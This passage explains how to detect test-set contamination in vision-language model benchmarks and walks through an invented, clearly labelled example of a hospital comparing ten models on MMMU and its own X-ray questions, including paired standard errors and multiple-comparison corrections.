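Another approach is to keep the question and change the picture. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to alter pictures so that a different answer became correct, for example by changing the number on a speed limit sign. They then deliberately trained models on the original test questions. After three passes through MMStar, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99% on the original questions and 56% on the altered ones. Without this training, it scored 62% on the originals and 78% on the altered ones, so the altered questions were easier.

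This is convincing evidence that the method catches heavy contamination, but light contamination is harder to detect. When Park and colleagues mixed another test into a much larger training set and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on it once, the model scored 51.8% on the original questions and 50.0% on the altered ones. The method flags any drop, but a 1.8-point drop on 440 questions could be chance. The method also works only for questions that need the image, which rules out many of MMMU's.

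Testers can also check whether a model has memorised a domain set. Lee and colleagues gave three frontier models the first 35% of long KMMMU questions, with the image, and asked them to write the rest. They found no strong sign of memorisation, even when they named the exam and year. But the models often refused to continue, so the check could have missed some memorisation. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exams, confirmed 56 memorised questions by comparing what models recalled with the original exam papers. These questions made up 2.1% of the total, and removing them didn't change its conclusions.

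### A procedure for 300 questions and ten models

Suppose that a hospital has written 300 X-ray questions and is considering ten models. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose models from as many families as possible.
2. Run MMMU and the X-ray questions with the same model versions, reasoning settings, prompts, length limits and marking script. Published MMMU scores come from too many different set-ups.
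3. Count refusals, unfinished answers and answers the script can't read, and fix any problems before going on.
4. Fit the trend line, then refit it without each family in turn and predict the missing models.
5. Compare the leading models question by question.

Here are invented results for ten models from six families, named P to U:

| Model | MMMU | X-rays | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 86 | 70 | +0.9 |
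| Q1 | 84 | 71 | +4.2 |
| R1 | 82 | 56 | −8.6 |
| P2 | 80 | 64 | +1.6 |
| S1 | 78 | 63 | +2.9 |
| Q2 | 76 | 60 | +2.1 |
| R2 | 74 | 49 | −6.6 |
| P3 | 72 | 55 | +1.6 |
| T1 | 70 | 54 | +2.8 |
| U1 | 68 | 48 | −0.9 |

The fitted line is X-ray score = 1.12 × MMMU − 27.3, with an R² of 0.72 and a typical residual of 4.5 points. Fitting the line without family R raises R² to 0.97 and lowers the typical residual to 1.5 points, but that line overestimates R1 by 11 points and R2 by 8. A hospital that had not tested family R would therefore have expected much smaller errors than the line makes on R1 and R2.

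MMMU puts R1 4 points ahead of S1, while S1 leads by 7 on the X-rays. To find out whether that lead could be chance, count the questions that only one of the two models got right. Say S1 alone was right on 48 and R1 alone on 27. With b and c as those counts divided by n, the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ) = √( (0.16 + 0.09 − 0.07²) / 300 ) = 2.9 points

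The 95% interval for S1's lead is therefore 1.4 to 12.6 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.0 points and the interval would include zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a rule of thumb for use when the answers to individual questions aren't available. The paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is 2.8 points here.

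Several things can change this error:

- **Related questions.** If the 300 questions are about 100 scans, three per scan, they contain less information than 300 separate ones. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the differences on questions about the same scan correlate at 0.5, the 2.9 points become 4.0, and S1's lead is no longer significant. The simplest remedy is to average the difference for each scan and calculate the error from the 100 averages.
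- **Repeat runs.** Models can answer the same question differently each time. If this causes two thirds of the variance, five runs per model would cut the error from 2.9 to 2.0 points. No number of runs would get it below 1.7, because the questions stay the same.
- **Many comparisons.** Ten models make 45 pairs, so about two pairs would look significantly different even if all ten models were equally good. Dividing the 5% threshold by 45 raises the required gap from 5.6 to about 9 points. With a shortlist of three models, chosen before anyone sees the X-ray scores, it would be about 7.

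The hospital should use the X-ray scores to choose among the ten models, since it has already measured what it cares about. Q1 and P1 are only 1 point apart, so it could choose between them on price. Detecting a real difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 2,100 questions.

The trend line is more useful when another model comes out. The hospital can skip that model if even the top of its 95% prediction interval is below Q1's 71%, which in this example means an MMMU score below about 78%. The hospital should run the X-ray test on any model that scores higher, and on any model trained specifically on X-rays, whatever its MMMU score, because such models could be far above the line.
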